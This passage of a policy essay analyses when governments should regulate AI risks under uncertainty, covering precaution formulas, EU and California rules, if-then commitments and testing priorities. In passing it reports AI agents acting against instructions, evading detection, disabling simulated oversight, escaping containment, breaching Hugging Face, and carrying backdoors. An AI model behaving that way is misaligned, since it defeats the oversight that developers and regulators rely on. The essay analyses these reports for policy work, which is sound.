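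Few people propose never acting, though. The usual alternative is to wait for better evidence and act if it confirms the risk. Let q be the probability that reliable evidence arrives in time to take the same measure. If the risk isn't real, the government that acted early has wasted C and the government that waited has saved it. If the risk is real and the evidence comes in time, both pay C and avert the same loss, so they end up equal. If the risk is real and the evidence comes too late, the government that waited saves C but suffers the avoidable loss eL. Acting now is therefore better when the chance of a real risk without timely warning, p(1−q), multiplied by eL − C, exceeds the chance of a false alarm, 1−p, multiplied by C. Rearranging gives

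p > C/[(1−q)eL + qC]

If evidence can't arrive in time (q = 0), the threshold is still 1%. It rises to about 2% at q = 0.5 and about 9% at q = 0.9. At q = 1 it reaches 100%, because a government that is certain of a timely warning gains nothing by acting before it comes.

Two officials might agree that p is 5% and still disagree about what to do. One who puts the chance of timely evidence (q) at 50% should act, because the threshold for p is then 2%, while one who puts it at 90% should wait, because the threshold is 9%. When p is 5%, waiting is right only if q is above about 81%. Two officials who put p at 3% and 30% should both act if they agree that q is 50%. Much of the apparent dispute about how dangerous AI is may therefore be about how much warning people will get. However, with these costs, someone who puts p below 1% should not act at any value of q.

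People can easily overestimate q by considering only whether scientists will find the evidence. Companies also have to disclose what they know, officials have to believe it, and a legislature has to act before the harm occurs. If the evidence has a 90% chance of appearing in time and the government then has a 60% chance of moving fast enough, q is only 54% and the threshold falls back to about 2%. Sunstein's point about political delay gives even someone who completely trusts the scientists a reason to favor early action.

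The recent incidents Bengio cites, in which AI agents acted against instructions, are a reason to raise p. They are also some reason to raise q, because they came to light before any catastrophe. How much to raise q depends on whether incidents involving more capable systems would also come to light in time, and Bengio says these agents tried to evade detection.

The model assumes that a measure costs the same and works equally well whenever a government adopts it. If rules become harder to impose as AI spreads, as Guterres expects, the case for acting now is stronger than the formula suggests. The model also assumes that the evidence is never misleading, that waiting causes no smaller harms in the meantime, and that a government without a warning never acts.

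Another assumption that favours early restrictions is that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not the government acts. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper in economic theory, drops this assumption and models people as learning about a technology both by waiting and by developing it. In the model, development is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Restraint now keeps open the option of halting later, but a complete halt would give up whatever people learn from development. The paper favours adaptive speed limits, which regulators can set without knowing exactly how a company learns or what it wants.

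*Technology Speed Limits* also argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. What people learned is a fair point against the letter, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence, since a sensible precaution against a 5% risk will look unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

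### Can precaution forbid both action and inaction?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) discusses one strong version, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Many researchers would say advanced AI meets this condition, but a strict licensing treaty might meet it too. A state that ignored the treaty could overtake the others and dominate them, or a few licensed companies could end up with enormous power. Bengio lists the concentration of power among the three global threats. The same rule would then require governments to restrict both advanced AI and the treaty meant to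 control it.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid this contradiction by setting a minimum level of evidence below which the principle doesn't apply. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution would cause harm also reaches that level. Another proposal is to consider only the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. Surgeons giving antibiotics to prevent an infection, for example, would ignore the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm just because it comes from the remedy.

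Steel's solution is to require proportionate precautions. Under his consistency test, the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Among the precautions that pass, his efficiency test favors the less costly ones. Steel applies the consistency test to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a preventive war, the principle can't justify one.

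For AI, these tests support some measures much more firmly than others. It is hard to see how a duty to report incidents could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe, so this duty passes even if the evidence for the AI risk is weak. A worldwide licensing system is harder to justify. Its supporters would need to require stronger support than a plausible mechanism, such as experimental evidence, and then show that the AI risk meets this standard and the dangers of licensing don't. They might succeed, but they would no longer be relying on weak evidence alone. Steel also lets people adjust how much evidence a version requires, so opponents can argue about which version to use. A government applying the tests can't ignore the harms of its own rules, but it can't use the tests to estimate how likely those harms are.

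The formula avoids paralysis because C already includes the harm a measure does, but a critic could then say that precaution is just cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the European Commission rejected that view in 2000. The EU's General Court has interpreted precaution as giving public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. This helps when a rule would save lives but reduce profits, though it is less useful if the rule would also delay a medicine, because lives would then be at stake either way.

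### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The formula has a weakness when the stakes are enormous. Suppose someone counts all future generations and makes eL a million times larger, at 200 million, while C stays at 2. Acting is then better than never acting if p is above one in a hundred million. Even with a 99% chance of timely evidence, acting now is better than waiting if p is above about one in a million. Almost any frightening scenario could pass that test, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to reject one.

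One reply is to consider only plausible threats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik asks for reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. Scientific arguments must support a threat's plausibility, and people can judge those arguments by their coherence, precision, simplicity and fit with known cases. An AI system that copies itself onto other computers would pass this test because computer worms already do that, but a machine that destroys the world through some unknown law of physics would not. The test rules out many poorly supported threats, but Resnik accepts that a plausible threat can still be almost impossible.

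Many supporters of early action reply that the probabilities aren't tiny, and cite experts' forecasts of extinction. If such figures are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor think, though, they can't show that p is above the threshold. Sceptics of AI risk can't show that p is below it either. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same problem for the welfare of AI systems. If people can't tell whether a system's probability of being sentient is above or below the threshold for precaution, they can't be confident about applying the principle.

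Losses that nobody has thought of are even harder to account for. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives some weight to a "residual state", which stands for everything missing from the list of foreseeable outcomes. Suppose that releasing a model is better than holding it back by 9 units across the foreseeable outcomes, after weighting, and that the residual state has a weight of 0.1. Holding the model back is still the better choice if it would be more than 90 units better in the residual state. On this approach, surprises are a legitimate reason for caution, but only if someone sets a limit on how bad they could be, because otherwise a large enough imagined surprise would justify stopping anything.

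Enormous stakes can also support the case against early action. If all future generations count, even a tiny chance that early restrictions permanently deprive them of some great benefit is an enormous expected loss, and it belongs in C. Someone who makes L astronomically large but leaves C at 2 has assumed the conclusion. Supporters of early action would do better to rely on ordinary catastrophes, such as a pandemic that kills millions, where they can compare L with C and p doesn't have to be tiny.

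### Early rules that do lasting harm

The 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that early policies may become entrenched. In the model, lasting harm from a policy raises its cost, C. Suppose C is 20 instead of 2 because a rule keeps new companies out of the market for decades. If the chance of timely evidence is 90%, p would have to be above 53% to justify acting now.

An irreversible law also weakens Sunstein's argument from options, because it removes the option of a different policy. The natural response is to write rules that governments can undo, for example by giving them an expiry date. If the government repeals a rule when timely evidence shows that the risk isn't real, and recovers half the cost, the threshold falls, as the table shows for eL = 200.

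| Chance of timely evidence (q) | Rule costs 2 | Rule costs 2, half recoverable | Rule costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 5% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 34% | 92% |

If the government could recover the whole cost, the threshold would stay at 1% for any q below 1. People who want to act early therefore have a strong reason to make their rules easy to repeal.

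Real rules are rarely that easy to undo. An expiry date doesn't bring back a company that closed or help patients who waited two extra years for a treatment. Companies that hold licences may lobby to keep the system, since it protects them from competitors, and a treaty among many countries is hard to amend. Repeal also requires evidence that a risk isn't real, which may never come, because a long period without an AI catastrophe could mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the rule worked.

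A government could also spend money to get evidence sooner. Suppose p is 5% and a rule costs 2. With a 50% chance of timely evidence, waiting has an expected cost of about 5, so imposing the rule now is better. If better monitoring raised that chance to 90%, the expected cost of waiting would fall to about 1.1, and the government could spend up to 0.9 on the monitoring and still do better than by imposing the rule now.

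## The case for policies that produce evidence

A government that pays for better monitoring has adopted part of the third answer to the evidence dilemma. People who favour this answer treat ignorance about a risk as a reason to demand information now. Many of them also want governments to decide in advance how they will respond if the news is bad, because a warning is of little use if the government then spends two years arguing about what to do.

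In the model of acting and waiting, a government with a 90% chance of getting timely evidence but only a 60% chance of moving fast enough has a 54% chance of a timely warning (q). If agreeing on the response in advance raised the 60% to 90%, q would be 81%, which is about where waiting becomes as good as acting now for a 5% risk. Agreeing in advance can therefore make it safer to hold off on strict rules, but only if the government carries out the agreed response.

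### Rules on how developers work

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two types. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation covers how they work, for instance by making them document their tests or report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule about nutrition labels is process. Scientists' uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful is a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a ban. It is also a reason to require labels sooner, because they cost little and help people find out whether the ingredient is harmful.

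Supporters of these policies assume that the missing information won't appear by itself. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that occasionally turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers may later show the documents to a jury. An engineer who emails a manager about a hazard can therefore leave the company more exposed to liability than one who never looked. If the law makes every developer assess and document its risks, developers have less to gain from not looking for them.

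Requiring developers to write safety reports doesn't guarantee candour, since cautious lawyers can make any report bland. Casper and colleagues propose letting other people check the documents. Officials would see them in full, the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. A developer whose safety plan was much less detailed than its rivals' would then be under pressure to explain why.

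They list 15 objectives, nine of which are documentation requirements. Developers would register their most advanced systems and describe each one's scale and intended uses. They would assess the risks themselves, commission an independent assessment and explain how they plan to reduce them. They would also report on how people use a system after release, on their security and computing power, and on whether they have a procedure for shutting the system down. Two more are the public access and the court comparisons. The other four are a government institute that studies and tests AI, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

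Casper and colleagues call all 15 objectives "risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt them without first deciding which risk matters most. This is attractive if demanding standards of proof distort priorities. But somebody still has to decide which risks an assessment must cover, as the EU did when its code of practice listed particular risks, and which events count as incidents. Those decisions also set priorities. A procedural rule can also block a release. If a developer needs an independent assessment before release and no qualified assessor is free, the rule acts as a ban until one is.

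### Seven jurisdictions in 2025, and what the EU has done since

Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions with their list in February 2025. Counting up their results gives this picture of the time:

| Jurisdiction | Adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
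| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only objective that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had all met was creating a government AI institute. No government let courts compare developers' documents. The two American proposals, on reporting models and computing power, came from an executive order that Donald Trump had already revoked.

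Part of the EU's lead came from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which the European Commission could not enforce until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

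### Where people who want strong evidence agree

People who ask for strong evidence before binding rules agree with much of this. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that governments encourage testing before release, both by developers and by trusted outsiders. The testers would have to disclose their working conditions, such as who paid them, how much time they had and whether they were free to publish bad results. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a test that found no problems was thorough or rushed.

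They also wanted governments to require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices to both officials and the public, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm. They proposed a system for reporting adverse events after a model is released, like the one the US government runs for cyberattacks. Nobody has yet agreed on who must report, what counts as an adverse event or who should be told.

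Bommasani and colleagues also want a legal safe harbour for outside researchers who follow set rules and report what they find responsibly. To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to "jailbreak" it, or get around its refusal to answer dangerous requests. Many companies' terms of service forbid this, so researchers who do it risk losing access or being sued. About 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such a safe harbour in May 2024.

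The main remaining difference is whether governments should be able to require testing before release. Casper and colleagues would allow this, while Bommasani and colleagues would "incentivize" testing. This disagreement is much narrower than the one over SB 1047.

### California's broader definition of evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts prediction and analysis as evidence, along with observed harm, so officials can use evidence to justify early rules. This evidence can come from simulations, mathematical models, tests in which experts try to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies. The report gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to see explode to know that it would cause enormous harm.

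The example is a little too convenient, because nuclear explosions and asteroid impacts have a well-tested theory behind them and AI risk does not. The writers recognise this and use a broad definition for that reason. But officials can't use a broad definition to decide how much weight a simulation deserves, or what to do when two historical comparisons support opposite conclusions. In practice, the definition stops people from dismissing a risk merely because the harm hasn't happened yet.

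The historical cases in the report mostly support openness. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies had internal documents on climate risk that the public did not see. The writers don't accuse AI companies of the same motives. Their conclusion is "trust but verify", so they want outside assessment and whistleblower protection as well as public disclosure.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows most of these recommendations. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It doesn't require outside assessments, which the report had called a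 key instrument, and it has no shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047.

SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and responds to them. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so a cautious company can end up with stricter obligations than a careless one.

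### If-then commitments and a worked example

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if specified evidence appears. The idea resembles the policy "blueprint" that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024, as Transformer noted at the time. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example on chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky helped develop the idea, is married to the president of Anthropic, and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

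The first step is to choose a "tripwire", a capability that would make extra protection necessary. In the example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person probably has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. These details matter because a model that helps a trained virologist may still be useless to a beginner.

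The next step is to set the required response. A developer whose model has the capability may release it only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release or even store the model, so in practice it would probably have to pause development as the model approached the tripwire.

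Then the developer needs a test. The ideal one would be an uplift study in which novices tried to make and release the weapon, but nobody can run that. Researchers could instead use a harmless pathogen that is about as difficult to handle, though this is still slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model, advising novices by text message as they work, to find out which steps people most need help with. Researchers could then turn those conversations into quick tests for real models.

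The choice of 10% also determines how large a trial must be. If each novice had a 10% chance of success, a trial would need at least 29 novices for the chance of them all failing to fall below 5%. A more cautious threshold of 1% would require 299, making it much harder to test directly.

Most developers in 2024 used cheaper tests that were deliberately easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but passing shows very little, because guiding someone through laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers. The tests therefore stop being reassuring as models improve. *The California Report* notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists by 2025.

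Karnofsky deals with this partly by adding a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire. Google did something similar for cyberattacks in 2025. Its tripwire was a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level but had crossed an earlier alert threshold, and Google thought a revised version might reach the tripwire within months. The drawback of a buffer is that a developer may pay for protection its model doesn't yet need.

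As with the blueprint, people can accept the arrangement without agreeing on how close the danger is, since a sceptic will expect to do little more than run tests. But Karnofsky concedes that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that voluntary promises are unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large profits. Some developers may also want an escape clause that releases them from their promises if a less careful competitor is about to overtake them, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Karnofsky expects that regulation, and probably international coordination, will eventually be necessary.

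### The EU's qualified alert

EU law includes a trigger that relies on expert judgement instead of a test score. A scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs "reason to suspect" either that the model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, a class whose developers have extra duties.

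"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, much lower than people who want strong evidence would accept for a ban. "Concrete identifiable risk" is more demanding, since it seems to require the panel to say what might go wrong and with which model. A general worry that advanced AI could escape control would probably not be enough. An alert must also describe the relevant facts and give reasons, so experts who suspect a danger but can't see inside the company may struggle to write one.

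Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer for measures such as restricting it. The Office can ask for more information before the two weeks begin. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

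So an alert only obliges the AI Office to consider acting. Recital 163, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers without requiring it to. Karnofsky's example is stricter because the developer has promised a particular measure. Experts also have little incentive to issue alerts, because the regulation offers them pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

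No alert had become public by early December 2026. An alert might exist without outsiders knowing, since the regulation doesn't list alerts among the things the panel's secretariat must publish. But the European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, doesn't mention any.

The alert was supposed to matter most in the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models from August 2025 to August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until June 2026, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). For about ten of those twelve months, the law provided for alerts but nobody could have issued one. A debate about standards of proof can easily miss this ordinary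 kind of failure.

By the time the panel began work, the Commission depended on it less. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, and the panel contributed questions. The Office asked about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The Office didn't need an alert because it already knew about the incidents and had its own powers. An alert would be more useful for a danger that the Commission had missed or preferred not to confront.

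### Paperwork, overreach and unused evidence

One objection is that 15 new duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome measures on the list, such as risk assessments. They also defend rules that apply only above a certain cost or amount of computing power. These are poor measures of danger, but if a registration rule covers a company unnecessarily, the company only has to fill in extra forms.

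This argument is convincing for registration but less so for independent assessments, which take time and may expose trade secrets. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, says the EU's "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests. Governments have a burden too, since documents are useful as evidence only if officials have the time and skill to read them.

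Another objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this may happen, but reply that it would be because the new information had persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. That is a good answer if the information is representative. But recorded incidents will rise once reporting is required, even if AI has become no more dangerous, and a legislature could easily mistake better reporting for growing harm. *The California Report* also warns that early policy choices tend to persist and so should be made carefully. A poor reporting system could therefore last for decades.

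The opposite worry, that nobody will act on the evidence, has better support so far. The problem begins with incidents that never become formal evidence. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act did cover another incident, in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, but that it may not cover future ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

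SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if someone dies or is injured. An escape that causes no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A government would want to know about harmless escapes before a harmful one happens.

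Even clear evidence may not lead to action if people can reinterpret the trigger afterwards. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The essay argues that models have since met or nearly met all these triggers, and that companies should pause. This is not quite a fair test, because it is easy to choose triggers in hindsight, but it shows why the wording matters. A company facing a costly pause could easily dispute "looks like", but would have much less room to dispute a 10% success rate in a trial whose design it had accepted beforehand.

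### Risks that nobody knows how to measure

Precise triggers are easiest to write for risks that people already know how to test. Karnofsky's example works because experts know how weapons are made and can run uplift studies with safe substitutes for the dangerous steps. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) states that it is still difficult to set thresholds for loss of control that would warrant mandatory mitigation. A government that acted only on measurable triggers could therefore end up with detailed protections against biological weapons and none against loss of control, even if its officials thought the two equally serious.

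Karnofsky also thinks if-then commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. For example, there is no single moment when a developer could have stopped a steady spread of fake intimate images. For such harms, governments may do better to monitor incidents and respond to them.

One response to the missing threshold is to delegate it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would let the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States, China and other countries decide when AI has come too close to loss of control. A commenter objected that this leaves the crucial details for later. The objection is right about the science, since nobody, including the institutes, knows how to measure how close AI is to loss of control. But delegation has a practical advantage, because the institutes could revise the threshold without every country having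 to renegotiate the treaty.

Expert judgement is another substitute, and here the vagueness of the EU's alert is partly a strength. If 31 experts on the panel had reason to suspect that a particular model might evade its developer's control, and could explain why, they could send an alert without a score from an agreed test. But developers can't predict what will trigger an alert, and the experts may disagree for the same reasons that kept anyone from writing a threshold.

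Governments could also use incidents as triggers. It is easier to recognise that a model has broken out of a test than to measure its general ability to escape control. Governments could require a developer whose model enters an outside computer system without permission to stop similar tests until independent experts have reviewed the cause. The breach of Hugging Face would have met that condition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the breach as a real case that combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, which may be better at hiding what they do. An incident trigger works only if small failures come before large ones and somebody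 notices them.

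## Do demanding standards favour risks that can be tested?

Some critics suspect that demanding standards of proof skew official priorities towards risks that can be tested, much as measurable triggers work better for biological weapons than for loss of control. Researchers have tests for some risks and not for others, and the tests produce numbers, such as the share of software flaws that a model finds. In the critics' account, risks with good numbers meet the standard, so officials give them priority and money, and the money pays for more tests. By the next review, the evidence for the tested risks is even stronger, while the evidence for the others looks no stronger than before.

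Critics argue that a demanding standard of proof turns uneven evidence into an order of priority that doesn't match the danger, and then makes the mismatch worse. Uneven evidence alone would not be much of a complaint, since every field has it.

### The argument from measurement

Casper and colleagues argue that policymakers who fixate on existing evidence will neglect some problems simply because they are hard to study. One of their examples is social bias in language models. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people, because insults are easy to spot. The model may still describe that group in subtly different language, which takes careful research to detect. A regulator who counted only insults would see fewer of them and might conclude that developers had solved the problem.

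More testing doesn't always help. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly measured a model's general capability. A regulator could therefore see scores on these tests rise with each new model and learn very little about safety.

They make a separate argument about harms that have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. But nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because even a shuttle with a 10% risk of disaster on every flight would complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

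Casper and colleagues don't apply either argument to misuse and loss of control. A biological attack carried out with AI's help would have no precedent, and neither would an AI system that escaped everyone's control, so a rule that demanded precedents would count against both risks. Only the argument about measurement gives a reason to expect misuse to rank above loss of control.

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats an AI company's safety framework as a measurement model, which uses things people can observe to estimate something they can't, in this case catastrophic risk. A court might similarly use a criminal record to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic looked at an AI model's results on weapons-related tasks, testers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and the conditions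 of its use before assigning the model to a safety level.

Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe covered only large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". This leaves out an AI arms race that makes war more likely, and several models that each seem safe but do great damage together. The definition suits the available tests, which mostly examine one model at a time. Kasirzadeh also finds no rigorous justification for setting the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and warns that a company could argue for a higher threshold to avoid stricter rules.

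These gaps don't neatly match the distinction between misuse and loss of control. Anthropic's policy covered both, and one of the cases that Kasirzadeh thinks it neglected is a form of misuse, in which attackers combine models that are harmless separately. For the higher safety levels, where tests are least reliable, Kasirzadeh suggests that companies take precautions by moving a model to a stricter level at a lower estimated risk, testing it for longer and releasing it in stages.

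### How a rule can reverse the order

A standard of proof can change the order of two risks even if everyone estimates both sensibly. Suppose risks A and B would each cause a loss of 1,000. Experts have tested A many times and put its probability between 0.5% and 2%, with a best estimate of 1%. They have hardly any tests for B and put its probability between 0.01% and 10%, with a best estimate of 2%.

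| Figure that officials use | Risk A | Risk B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1% | 2% | B |
| Demonstrated minimum | 0.5% | 0.01% | A |
| Highest figure not ruled out | 2% | 10% | B |

On the best estimates, the expected loss is 10 from A and 20 from B. Officials who count only what the evidence has firmly established will use the minimums, which are 5 for A and 0.1 for B. This halves the figure for A but divides the figure for B by 200, so A now looks 50 times as important as B.

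Some discount for B is reasonable. People who look for frightening possibilities tend to pick ones whose probability they have overestimated, and it is easy to be wrong about a risk with such a wide range. An official with good reason to cut the estimate for B by more than half should put A first. But the official would have to state that reason and others could challenge it, whereas the minimum rule applies a far larger discount without requiring anyone to defend it.

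Suppose the government divides its testing budget in proportion to the minimums. A gets 98% of the money. The new tests narrow A's range to between 0.9% and 1.1%, so its minimum rises even though the best estimate is still 1%. B's minimum is still 0.01% because almost nobody has studied it, so A's share of the next budget rises to 99%.

A sensible testing programme would do nearly the opposite. Suppose a measure costs 4 and would completely prevent either loss. It is worth adopting if the probability of the loss is above 0.4%. A's whole range is above 0.4%, so the government should adopt the measure against A straight away, and narrowing the range further won't change that. B's range runs from far below 0.4% to far above it, so a good test for B could change the government's decision.

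National risk registers have a related difficulty because they usually plot hazards by likelihood and impact. If each column of the chart covered a fivefold range of likelihood, A would fit into one or two columns, while B would spread over at least five. Officials could enter B at its minimum or its best estimate, or put it on a separate list of risks that nobody can score. The separate list is probably the most honest choice, but a risk without a score can't easily compete for money with risks that have one.

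Spending more on protection against a well-tested risk can still make sense. Suppose the same money would halve A but reduce B by only a tenth, because people understand A better. Spending it on A would then avert an expected loss of 5, compared with 2 for B. So a budget that favours misuse doesn't by itself prove that officials have ranked the risks wrongly.

### What kind of evidence each risk has

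The table sorts what Bengio and colleagues found about four risks in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers evidence published before December 2025.

| | Fraud and deepfakes | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm seen | Many documented cases | Attackers use AI in real operations | None reported | None reported |
| Capability measured | Listeners took cloned voices for real ones 80% of the time | An agent found 77% of the flaws planted in a competition | A model beat 94% of experts at solving virology laboratory problems | Some relevant skills, but agents fail at long tasks |
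| Laboratory signs | People struggle to identify deepfakes | Systems probe test networks on their own | One trial with harmless substitutes found substantial help, and earlier ones found little or none | Models have disabled simulated oversight |
| Still theoretical | Little | Attacks that AI runs from start to finish | Whether novices could overcome the material barriers | How the skills would combine in the real world |
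| Verdict | Harm established, scale unknown | AI helps attackers, effect on the number of attacks unknown | Help to novices not ruled out, real effect uncertain | Beyond current systems, future likelihood disputed |

If officials accepted only past harm as evidence, fraud and cyberattacks would qualify, but biological weapons and loss of control would not. Biological weapons qualify only if officials also accept measurements of what AI systems can do. They are therefore the most informative case, because a body that gives them high priority can't be applying a strict standard of proven harm.

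Even the best-documented harm has poor statistics. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them, but for fraud Bengio and colleagues found mostly individual incidents, partly because embarrassed victims and institutions don't report them. A standard that required reliable figures on frequency would exclude fraud, even though everyone agrees it is happening.

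The risk that AI helps people make biological weapons is also harder to test than the suspected loop would suggest. Researchers who study it may accidentally break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and much of the relevant data is secret. An industry consortium still funded another study in 2025 of how much AI helps novices. In this case, people seem to have decided the danger was important before they worked out how to measure it.

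Bengio and colleagues report that most leading developers now test new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control, such as acting on their own and evading oversight. But experts don't agree on which capabilities, at what level and in what combination, would be enough for loss of control to occur, so a developer can measure a model's score and still not know whether it is alarming.

### "Demonstrable risks" at the US testing centre

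In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre is the government's main point of contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it also leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and loss of control is not among the examples.

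This looks like an official version of the rule that favours A over B, although "demonstrable" means only that somebody could show the risk. Nobody has shown that AI led to a biological attack, so the wording seems to require a possible test rather than proof of harm. "Such as" also leaves room for other risks.

The examples only loosely match the strength of the evidence. Fraud has caused far more documented harm than AI-assisted chemical weapons, but it is not on the list, presumably because the evaluations are about national security. Chemical weapons are on the list, although Bengio and colleagues say that evaluators have given them less attention than biological weapons.

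Testability is a weaker explanation for another part of the mandate. The centre must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model behave in a particular way) and "other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversary countries. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues write that nobody has established whether this kind of tampering is feasible in practice. The evidence is therefore about as tentative as it is for loss of control, and the tests would be similar, since both look for hidden behaviour. The mandate names hidden behaviour as a target when a foreign rival may have planted it, but not when it arises by accident in an American company's training.

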